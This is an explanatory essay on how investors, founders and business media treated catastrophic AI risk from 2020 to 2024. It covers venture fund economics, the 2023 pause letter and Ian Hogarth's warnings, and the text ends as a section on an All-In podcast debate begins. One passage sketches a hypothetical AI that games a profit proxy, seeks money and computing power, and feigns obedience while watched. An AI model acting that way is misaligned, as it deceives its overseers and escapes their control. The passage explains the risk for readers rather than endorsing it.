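# How Investor and Startup Commentary on Catastrophic AI Risk Changed, 2020 to 2024

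## Who was speaking, and what they were speaking about

Venture capitalists, startup founders and the business writers who follow them wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI) between 2020 and 2024, and they twice changed how they treated the question of whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control. At first they mostly ignored the question or joked about it. In 2023 well-known investors and founders began to discuss catastrophe as a real possibility. A campaign against the idea followed within months, and by 2024 it had reached California, where venture firms fought a bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. Most of these people earned their living from technology companies, so knowing how they made money makes their arguments easier to weigh.

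### How a venture fund makes money

A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. The outside investors, known as limited partners, are mostly institutions such as university endowments, foundations, pension funds and insurers. The firm's own partners choose the companies, and the limited partners have no say. According to Kupor's *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016), the firm's partners contribute 1 to 3% of the capital themselves. Most funds last ten years and can be extended by a year two or three times. The firm's partners take an annual fee tied to the size of the fund, and usually 20% of its profits.

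Kupor, a partner at the Californian firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives the example of a $100 million fund that sells its stake in one company for $60 million. If every other investment has failed, the fund has lost money. The whole $60 million goes to the limited partners, and the firm will struggle to raise another fund. If the remaining companies appear to be worth $140 million, the fund is in profit on paper, and the firm's partners may keep $12 million of the $60 million. If that paper value later disappears, they must return the $12 million. A firm's income therefore depends on a few sales that may be years away, and its future depends on the goodwill of the people who might supply the next fund.

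Those few sales matter far more than the rest. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, cites data from the firm Correlation Ventures in which 65% of investment rounds failed to return the money put in and only 4% returned more than ten times as much. At those rates, a fund with 25 investments can expect about sixteen losers and one big winner. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, used the investor Horsley Bridge's records of hundreds of funds going back to 1985 to calculate that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The great funds lost money on their investments more often than the good ones, but made up for it with winners that returned almost 70 times the stake on average.

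A venture fund can lose only its stake in a failed investment, but missing a very successful company can cost it a decade's profit. Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, was still making this point in 2025, when the notes to his podcast with Jack Altman, the brother of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, listed "why missing a great company matters more than backing a bad one" among the topics (Andreessen and Altman, 2025). Partners therefore have good reason to focus on how large a company could become, which is one possible explanation for their silence about catastrophe before 2023.

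### Why investors publish

Venture firms need a stake in the rare big successes, and the most promising founders can choose their investors, so firms compete to win them over, partly by publishing. Axios' *The new media mogul* (2021) reported that venture firms had long used articles and podcasts to recruit talent and attract entrepreneurs, and that founders often mentioned a16z's blog posts or research in pitch meetings. Fortune reported in 2017 that the industry expected partners to be "thought leaders" and that communications staff sometimes ghostwrote their blog posts, so the named partner may not have written a given post.

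Andreessen Horowitz took this furthest. By early 2021, according to Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz*, roughly a tenth of its 200 staff worked in marketing, and its former in-house analyst Benedict Evans liked to call it "a media company that monetizes through VC." Newcomer also wrote that the firm had largely stopped cooperating with reporters. Margit Wennmachers, who ran its communications, strenuously disputed many of the article's facts, but the firm's own later description of its media arm is consistent with the article's portrayal. The firm offers the companies it backs videos, podcasts, essays and tweets for launch day, to help them recruit staff and find customers.

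Podcasts worked in a similar way. *All-In*, hosted by four entrepreneurs and investors (Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks), became one of the most popular in Silicon Valley. A person familiar with its production told the journalist Julia Black that the hosts used it to find deals, build their brand and gain recognition from limited partners. This account comes from one anonymous source, though such motives are ordinary for investors.

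Investors also sought to influence policy. In December 2023 a16z announced that it would donate to members of Congress who shared its aims, and co-founder Ben Horowitz called the firm "one-issue voters" on technology. Axios reported the announcement in *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* and remarked that when investors signal their views it is "always about marketing their firms." "Always" is too strong, because a partner with a commercial reason to say that technology saves lives may also believe it.

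### The groups and their stakes

Venture firms held shares in AI companies and wanted more, but their other interests and their opinions differed. Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT. General Catalyst and other firms set up Responsible Innovation Labs, which published voluntary AI guidelines in late 2023 after feedback from the US Commerce Department. Andreessen publicly responded "Absolutely not" to the group's pledge.

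Accelerators such as Y Combinator give very young companies a little money and a few months of advice in return for shares. They back many startups, so they care a lot about anything that makes a startup harder or more expensive to launch.

The founders of AI labs train the most capable models themselves. Sam Altman had also been a startup founder and an investor. His startup, Loopt, raised money from the venture firm Sequoia Capital. He was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with the mission of building AI to benefit all humanity (Stanford eCorner, 2024). The labs could both lose and gain from the risk debate. Safety rules would bind them first, but talk of world-ending power also advertises their product, and expensive rules can keep smaller rivals out. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists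 whether AI companies gain from attention to extinction as one of several open disputes.

Many more founders built on models that other firms had trained. Jasper and Copy.ai, which sold tools for writing marketing copy, are early examples. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*, an essay from September 2022, described such products as a "little brain" on top of the "big brain" of a general model. Their founders needed cheap, reliable access to those models, so a rule written for the labs could affect them by changing the models' price or availability. Andreessen Horowitz later centered its campaign against regulation on these companies, which it called "Little Tech."

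Business media reported the argument and sometimes took part in it. Fortune and Axios covered investors as outsiders, while newsletters often had closer ties to them. Ben Thompson's *Stratechery*, which analyses technology companies, published a long interview with Andreessen in June 2023. StrictlyVC's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI* comes from a podcast co-hosted by Alex Gove, who had been a journalist and a venture capitalist. Newcomer pointed out that his newsletter ran on Substack, a company in a16z's portfolio. Such ties influenced what seemed worth passing on, though they did not dictate what anyone wrote. Within days of Sequoia's essay, Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) told its readers that the firm was "literally requesting people start new AI companies."

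### What counts as catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk covers mass death and lasting loss of human control, whether people cause them deliberately with AI or AI systems cause them by acting on their own. Existential risk is the extreme case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential.

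Misuse is the easier of the two routes to picture. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Its 1995 poison attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an AI system could guide a group with the same aims through making a new pathogen, which, unlike a gas, would keep spreading after the attack. In a 2022 experiment they cite, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Attackers would then have to turn a proposed molecule into a weapon. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found it hard to judge how much the practical difficulty of obtaining such weapons holds attackers back.

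Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Suppose a company trains a system to raise its reported profits and lets it trade, sign contracts and hire. Reported profit is only a stand-in for what the owners want, and a capable system may raise it in ways they would hate. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption would help it do so, which gives it a reason to acquire all three. If the owners would stop this on discovering it, the system also has a reason to look obedient while they are watching. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these steps as proxy gaming, power-seeking and deception. The outcome would be catastrophic if a society lost control of systems it could not switch off or do without. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, a point that many who dismissed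 the risk in 2023 missed.

Biased decisions, misinformation and job loss are separate from catastrophic risk. A hiring tool that marks down women and a flood of fake news both do real harm, but neither kills on a mass scale or takes control away from humans. Researchers have quarrelled over which kind of harm deserves more attention. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and critics who worked on present harms objected that it favoured speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues, who recount the dispute, argue that the two supposed camps overlap and that many views fit neither.

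The boundaries blur in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves discuss propaganda and mass unemployment as dangers that could contribute to something worse. Investors routinely blurred the boundaries in their commentary. In its summary of what venture capitalists disagreed about at the end of 2023, Axios grouped societal bias with existential risk under "safety" and added that some investors regarded safety debates as mostly censorship. An investor who attacked "AI safety" in that period may have been objecting to a chatbot's refusal to discuss politics.

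### Sorting the texts

Most of what these people published falls under four stances. Bracketing means writing about AI at length but leaving out catastrophic risk, without arguing that it is false. Mockery means treating the risk as a joke or a film plot, without further argument. Engagement means treating it as a question that needs an answer, whatever the answer. Opposition means arguing in public that the concern is mistaken or harmful, or lobbying against rules based on it.

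A reader can classify a text by whether it raises catastrophe, whether it gives reasons, and whether it leaves the matter open. Omitting catastrophe counts as bracketing only where the subject had a natural place. Sequoia's 2022 essay qualifies because it imagines life decades ahead and has a section headed "Hurdles and Risks," which names copyright, trust and safety, and costs. Two of the firm's partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, later discussed the essay on a podcast. NVIDIA's summary, *Sequoia Capital’s Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI*, mentions biased or harmful outputs and the need for regulation, but not catastrophe. On that evidence the podcast is also bracketing, though the hour-long conversation may have covered more.

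Altman is a clear example of engagement. He said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future*), but he was also selling the technology and thought its good side was awesome. People can be engaged without being gloomy or wanting to slow down, and even if they put the chance of disaster very low, as long as evidence could still change their estimate.

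Five months later, Andreessen took the opposing side. In a 7,000-word essay, which Gordon (2023) covered in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, he ridiculed the idea of killer robots "like you see in the movies." He then argued against the alleged risks one at a time, with separate headings for whether AI will kill everyone and whether it will ruin society (Andreessen, 2023). He told Thompson that the worry was "atechnical, ascientific, kind of hysterical," in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted.

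Other cases are harder to classify. Earlier in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten a reporter, Andreessen posted a line he said he had overheard: "This thing will be President in two years." The Daily Dot took this as pleasure at the bot's bad behaviour. It may equally be a joke about politicians, and it is poor evidence of mockery because it does not mention catastrophe. Vinod Khosla's remark of December 2023 is clearer. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) quotes him as saying that the danger of sentient AI killing people was "not worthy of conversation." That is opposition, because it asks others to drop the subject, but it covers only sentient machines, not misuse. Khosla has also predicted that AI will automate 80% of high-value jobs by 2030, so a single label would not accurately describe his view of "AI risk".

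### What public statements can show

Silence was the prominent stance first, then discussion, then opposition, but many individuals did not follow that order. Some had worried about AI for years before 2023 and continued to worry. Others opposed the idea of catastrophic AI risk from the first time they addressed it, and many never addressed it at all. If one group of people spoke up in early 2023 and a different group later that year, the overall tone could change without anyone changing their mind. Only statements by the same person at different dates can show that the person changed their mind.

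The people who spoke most were also not a representative sample of investors. A firm with twenty people in marketing produces far more text than a partnership of four, and a partner at a small fund who never wrote about AI does not appear in the record. One partner's essay can't be taken as the view of a whole firm. Posts from a16z, for example, carry a notice that the views are the individual's and not the company's.

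Private opinion is even harder to establish. The notes to the Andreessen and Altman podcast list "preference falsification," the habit of voicing opinions one does not hold, and "what founders can't say out loud" among its topics. Founders need investors' money and engineers' goodwill, so they have reasons to keep quiet about whatever views are unpopular at the time. Some critics infer motives directly from financial interest. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capital profits from grand promises about AI, and that investors who back projects meant to safeguard humanity's future gain standing as its guardians. The argument is a useful warning, but it applies equally to investors who dismiss the risk of extinction and those who warn of it, so it cannot be used to determine which of them are sincere.

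## Why most investors left catastrophe out, 2020 to 2022

The idea that AI could destroy humanity was familiar in Silicon Valley well before 2020. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for it in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Bostrom's best-known example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who might interfere. Investors who wrote about AI from 2020 to 2022 almost certainly knew about the subject, yet most of them left it out, partly because of how prominent people had talked about it in the decade before.

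### Jokes and dismissals from the 2010s

In 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, believed that AI was dangerous and went on looking for companies to fund. That June, Altman told a conference hosted by Airbnb that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. The line sounds flippant on its own, but *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reports that Altman also wanted the US government to commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and had just invested in a company doing such work. Four months earlier, Altman had written on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter). Galef (2015), who covered the talk in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety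 Research'* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, took the concern as sincere.

Andrew Ng's dismissal was better argued. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He made the comparison in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) reposted that February. Ng argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation systems had already been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated far worse than people. Ng said that evil machines might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody could do productive work on the problem now. When the interviewer asked about the next 40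 years, Ng did not answer directly. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he was more worried about lost jobs, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

The Mars comparison holds only if the danger is centuries away. It also covers only machines that go wrong by themselves, not people who use AI to make weapons. Still, it was a real argument from someone who built the systems, and it gave less technical people a respectable reason to avoid discussing the danger.

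In February 2016 Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, asked Mark Zuckerberg whether Musk's fear of AI overpowering humans was valid or hysterical. Zuckerberg replied, "I think it is more hysterical," in an exchange that the Italian blogger Mantellini (2016) copied out at the time. His reason, quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, was that machines would go on serving humans "unless we really mess something up." Safety researchers would agree but worry about that exception. By July 2017 Zuckerberg's tone had hardened, and Fortune (2017) quoted him calling people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible.

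Zuckerberg may have had a commercial reason for opposing Musk's warnings about AI. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone them down, because lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Neither Ng nor Zuckerberg was a venture capitalist, and it would be hard to prove that any investor kept quiet because of them. Some investors had already acted on the risk. Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman had put money into the Y Combinator-led project that became OpenAI, partly to guard against a machine takeover. But anyone in technology who raised extinction in those years risked sounding hysterical or ignorant of how the software worked, so a venture capital partner who needed engineers' respect had little to gain by raising it.

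### GPT-3 and the talk of new companies

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, gave investors a reason to look at the question again. It was a language model, a system that predicts the next word of a text, and it had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. Earlier systems had needed separate training for each job, but GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or finish a story after one or two examples. This was evidence against Ng's position, since more text and computing power had produced considerable generality without a very different kind of algorithm.

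On 29 July 2020, Andreessen Horowitz published a podcast about GPT-3, *16 Minutes on the News #37* (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), in which Frank Chen explained the model to the host, Sonal Chokshi. They mostly discussed what a startup could do with it. Chen imagined a company that raises $10 million and spends half of it on data, specialists and rented computers. He said a later version of GPT-3 might cut that spending to $100,000, but that it was too early to know.

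They did discuss harm. Chen explained that OpenAI had held back its earlier model for fear that people would flood the web with fake news, and that a system trained on the whole internet would repeat the racism found there. Chen proposed a filter between the model and the user, which anyone could inspect and adjust. Chen also expected some tasks in people's jobs to disappear and new ones to replace them. Chen wondered whether GPT-3 might be the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, and called the prospect "tantalizing."

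Neither speaker then asked whether people could control such a system, though the conversation had reached the natural place for the question, so this is bracketing in the strict sense. Chen's filter would not have settled that question. A filter can catch a sexist paragraph because a reader can see what is wrong with it, but it is much less effective against a system that behaves well while people are checking.

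A second a16z podcast, from October 2020, came closer. In *Tracking the Trends* (Gil, Kamvar and Dixon, 2020), the investor Elad Gil said that once machines could write, edit and copy their own code, "we're really shifting from a technology to a life form." He reasoned that intelligence evolved through copying, mutation and selection, and that software could go through all three far faster than animals. He suggested that such a life form might first appear on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, because programs there could compete for real money.

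Self-copying software that earns its own income and that no one oversees is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Gil called it "a long time away" and "fascinating to watch." The a16z partner Chris Dixon replied that computers might offer a mathematician five proofs to choose from. Gil wondered what GPT-20 or GPT-50 would be like and whether it could write a *Twilight* novel, and the three moved on to startups that build houses and run banks. None of them mentioned the danger, though they didn't sound as if they were avoiding a sensitive topic.

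### What the boom of 2022 left out

Two years later the models were cheaper and better, and more essays about them appeared. The week Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, Workweek also listed new pieces by Ben Thompson and the investor Sarah Guo, and counted a few dozen startups already under way.

Sequoia's essay, the example of bracketing given earlier, spends only two sentences on "Hurdles and Risks." The rest is about markets. It estimates that generative AI could make billions of workers at least 10% more efficient and so create trillions of dollars of value, and it ends by giving founders two partners' email addresses. It also lists biology and chemistry among the fields where people were building new models, with the aside "generative proteins and molecules, anyone?" That same year, in the experiment described earlier, a drug-discovery system proposed chemical weapons. Misuse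 of that kind didn't require a sentient machine or decades of further progress, so its omission can't be explained by the risk being remote. More likely, the essay left it out because it was written to attract founders, and such writing rarely discusses dangers of this kind.

Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) published *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* for a16z on 16 November, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay argues that AI will replace artists long before programmers, because a picture only has to look good while a program has to be correct. One of the writers trained an image model on personal photographs for about 50 cents, and each new picture then cost about a tenth of a cent. An artist working for an hour at $10 would cost ten thousand times as much. The essay acknowledges the damage to illustrators and cites a study in which 40% of AI-written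 code had security flaws in high-risk situations. It nevertheless calls generative AI "strictly a positive tool" for founders, which shows how little the writers expected to be challenged. But catastrophe had no obvious place in an essay on pictures and code, so this is weaker evidence than Sequoia's that investors were setting the subject aside.

Gil's August 2022 essay, *AI Revolution*, was an exception. It began as a guide for founders, sorting companies into those that supply models, those that build new products on them, and established firms that should "just add AI," and went on to chips and hiring. Near the end, Gil returned to digital life forms and, unlike in the 2020 podcast, called competition with them a potential existential threat. He thought the most probable outcome was that humanity would serve as a "boot-loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over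 control) for AI, which would then become the dominant species in the solar system. He wrote that many leading researchers he knew expected AGI in 5 to 20 years. He compared the hope that a future AI would love its makers to a religious belief in the rapture, and joked in a footnote that "it is all paperclips anyways."

This counts as engagement by the tests used here, since Gil raised the danger, gave reasons and left the timing open. But although Gil thought humanity's replacement likely, the advice to founders would have been the same without those paragraphs. The essay closes by looking forward to "many exciting things," and in October Gil followed it with *AI*, a post on whether startups or established firms would capture the profits.

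### Why the danger did not change the deals

An invented example can show why leaving catastrophe out was financially consistent. Suppose a partner must choose between two deals, worth $100 million and $60 million to the fund, and there is a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that makes both worthless. Multiplying each value by the 95% chance of survival gives its expected value, the average over what might happen. The expected values are $95 million and $57 million, so the first deal is still worth more.

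| Illustration (not real deals) | First deal | Second deal |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, no rule | $100 million | $60 million |
| 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both | $95 million | $57 million |
| A rule that halves the first deal, no catastrophe | $50 million | $60 million |
| The rule and the 5% chance together | $47.5 million | $57 million |

The chance of catastrophe reduces both figures in the same proportion, so the first deal stays ahead. At a 50% chance, it would be worth $50 million against $30 million for the second. Putting the money into government bonds would not help if the bonds would also be worthless after a catastrophe. A rule that applies to only one of the companies does change the order, so on these numbers an investor has a financial reason to study draft regulations but not extinction.

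However, the partner would have to think the rule more than 80% likely before switching to the second deal. If the deals were worth $100 million and $98 million, a 5% chance would be enough, but nobody can value a young startup that precisely. Regulation of powerful models looked remote in 2022, which fits investors' neglect of regulation too. Timing also fits their neglect of catastrophe, because a disaster at the far end of Gil's range would come after a fund raised in 2022 had closed and its partners had collected their profits.

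In the same example, the fund would still expect to make more from the first company even if funding it raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 40%. The first company's expected value would fall to $60 million, still more than the second's $57 million, because the calculation includes only the fund's own losses.

Real investors care about more than returns. They and their children would die in the catastrophe too, so a partner who truly expected one might refuse a profitable deal. Altman's investment in safety research suggests that such fears could influence funding even in 2015. Some catastrophes would also hurt some companies more than others. A severe pandemic would ruin an airline sooner than a software firm, so the chance of one could change which of two deals an investor prefers.

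The effect of reputation is harder to judge. A firm linked to a disaster, or even to a frightening product, might lose founders and limited partners. But in 2020 a firm that talked about machines taking over could lose some credibility with the same people, so concern for reputation probably encouraged silence until respected researchers began to speak up.

The example fails most clearly when safety is part of what a company sells. Customers may pay more for a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts, and that alone may make the company a more valuable investment. Some of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it controllable, and a few investors had already put large sums into a company that offered both.

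### The investors who paid for safety

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, had supported research on existential risk for years. In an interview with Edge, he said that a physics degree teaches people to build a picture of the world without bending it to fit their wishes, and that physicists were over-represented among the groups he funded. The field was tiny when he entered it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of its two established institutes at about $1 million each, and Musk had just given $10 million for research grants. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then working closely with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who became one of the largest donors to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. AI safety was one of the movement's main causes.

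Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded under Dario and Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led its first large round, $124 million in 2021, and Anthropic named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), the startup billed itself as a "safety and research" company. It planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them, and build more human feedback into their use. A business customer could want all of that without thinking about extinction, so the investors need not have shared Tallinn's fears.

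The next round was much bigger. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic had about 40 employees, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee. Tallinn invested again, and Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who both worked in Bankman-Fried's businesses, also took part.

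Anthropic named no venture capital firms among its investors in either round. Most were wealthy individuals, along with a nonprofit concerned with emerging risks, and most did not answer to limited partners or have to close a fund after ten years. This supports the explanation that other investors were silent because these pressures made safety irrelevant to a fund. The evidence is not conclusive, since Tallinn and Moskovitz had come to the subject through ideas and friendships that most venture partners did not share. Both were also buying part of an AI company that might make them richer.

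A few investors expressed concern without funding a lab. Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who publish the annual State of AI report, warned in 2021 that safety research lagged behind the commercial and military use of AI.

### FTX and the name of effective altruism

Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist of 2022. He said he had gone into finance to give the money away, and his charitable foundation, the FTX Future Fund, planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. In August 2022, *Time* magazine put effective altruism on its cover.

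In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because billions of dollars of deposits had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money for charity, publicly expressed outrage at the apparent fraud. Bankman-Fried then told a Vox reporter in private messages, which Vox published, that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

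When FTX collapsed, groups that had counted on its Future Fund lost their funding, and some later returned money to the bankruptcy estate. Critics of effective altruism could also now say that people who claimed to calculate the good of all humanity had celebrated a thief. This was a fair criticism of how the movement judged its donors, and of reasoning in which large future benefits might seem to excuse present wrongs. It had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but many people in technology now heard about AI risk and the scandal together. An investor who disliked talk of extinction could dismiss it by pointing to who had funded the research.

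FTX's collapse cannot explain why investors had been silent before it, because nearly all the commentary described here was published while Bankman-Fried was still admired. ChatGPT was released nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, so public interest in AI risk grew just as the effective altruism movement, which had funded much of the research, lost its good reputation. Anthropic kept the money it had raised from FTX, and in 2024 FTX's administrators sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for more than $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

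## How investors and founders came to discuss extinction in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the labs sped up over the following months. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built its technology into the Bing search engine, Google released a rival chatbot called Bard, and in March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. Six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war.

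Some founders talked about the danger before anyone campaigned on it. Altman made the "lights-out" remark in January. In a February statement on AGI, OpenAI acknowledged that the leading labs might eventually need to get outside review before training new systems and to limit how fast they added computing power. A month later, campaigners quoted that passage back to the company.

### The pause letter

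Investors and founders discussed extinction in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark. OpenAI had said that review might be important "at some point," and the institute replied, "That point is now." The letter called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs could keep improving their existing systems. During the pause, they would write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the rules.

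Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define "more powerful." Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, and applying the pause above some threshold. That would have made the rule easier to check, because very large training runs need very large data centres. But OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so nobody outside the company could say exactly where the threshold would fall.

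The institute also asked for permanent changes: a regulator for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on machine-made content, independent auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It warned of propaganda, job loss, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation, and a founder who signed might have been worried about any of these. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw it only when asked to sign, and the staff acknowledged that some of these signatories did not fully agree with it.

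By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatures. The business people Kahn listed among the signatories included Elon Musk; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had helped to create the image generator Stable Diffusion; Connor Leahy of the AI lab Conjecture; Evan Sharp, co-founder of Pinterest; and Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. All six had founded companies, and Kahn identified none of them as a partner in a venture firm. Two days later the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives among the signatories, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The number of chief executives is weak evidence of business opinion, since anyone who runs a two-person company can use the title. Pranksters had also added false names after the letter leaked early, although the institute said it had since verified the most prominent ones.

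Some signatories stood to gain from a pause. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, had since criticised its shift to commercial work, and set up a rival lab, xAI, in the same month as the letter. A pause in frontier development would have given a new lab time to hire and buy chips. But Musk had been warning about AI and funding safety research since well before OpenAI had a product, so rivalry explains the timing of his signature better than it explains his concern.

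The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer among the first 1,125 names, but nobody from OpenAI. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause." An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

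Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear of evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, called the moratorium "a terrible idea." In the remarks Kahn reported, he no longer argued that the danger was centuries away. He objected instead that advanced AI was already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a pause. He thought that governments would hold back competition and set a bad precedent if they halted technologies they did not understand. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that the letter exaggerated what the models could do, and so would help the companies it was meant to restrain.

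In response to the fear that other countries would catch up, the institute's staff wrote that six months was too short for that and that nobody would win by launching a system that might be uncontrollable. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, but billions of dollars of investors' money did not depend on which of those biologists finished first. No lab paused, and in September Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that the executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

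### Ian Hogarth's essay

On 13 April the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI startups and co-founded the venture firm Plural. He wanted the companies in his own industry to slow down.

Hogarth used the phrase "God-like AI" for a system that people might be unable to control or understand, and that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to Longreads' summary and extract, he saw two paths to disaster, one already harming particular groups of people and another that could quickly affect all life on Earth. He thus acknowledged the concerns of critics focused on present harms while still warning of a global catastrophe.

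Hogarth explained the second path with a thought experiment borrowed from Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks a very capable machine to make the oceans less acidic. Its officials know that a badly worded goal is dangerous, so they add that any by-products must not be toxic or harm fish, but they don't think to mention oxygen. The machine designs a catalyst that multiplies by itself and meets every condition. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

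A sceptic could reply that chemists would test the catalyst in a tank before putting it into the sea. That is a good answer for any system whose work people can still check, but a weaker one if the machine's designs are too complicated for its testers or its owner is in too much of a hurry to test them. Hogarth's argument therefore depends heavily on the race between the labs, which his proposals addressed. He wanted companies to spend more on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to cooperate more, put safety first and accept some government oversight.

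Hogarth had given a similar warning in 2021, so the essay restated an existing opinion more forcefully, in a newspaper that investors read. His next move is better evidence of how seriously he took the risk. In June the British government made him chair of a new taskforce on the most general AI models. The government gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the body that had bought Covid vaccines, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Tech Monitor reported that he would give up his AI investments to take the job. The post brought him influence, but selling AI shares in the summer of 2023 was expensive.

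### The *All-In* debate

The day after Hogarth's essay appeared, the four hosts of *All-In* spent about 35 minutes arguing over whether a government agency should approve AI models before release. The transcript of All-In's *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update* does not label the speakers, but the hosts often call one another by name, and a summary by Summify attributes the main positions to the same people. A few short interjections could belong to more than one host.

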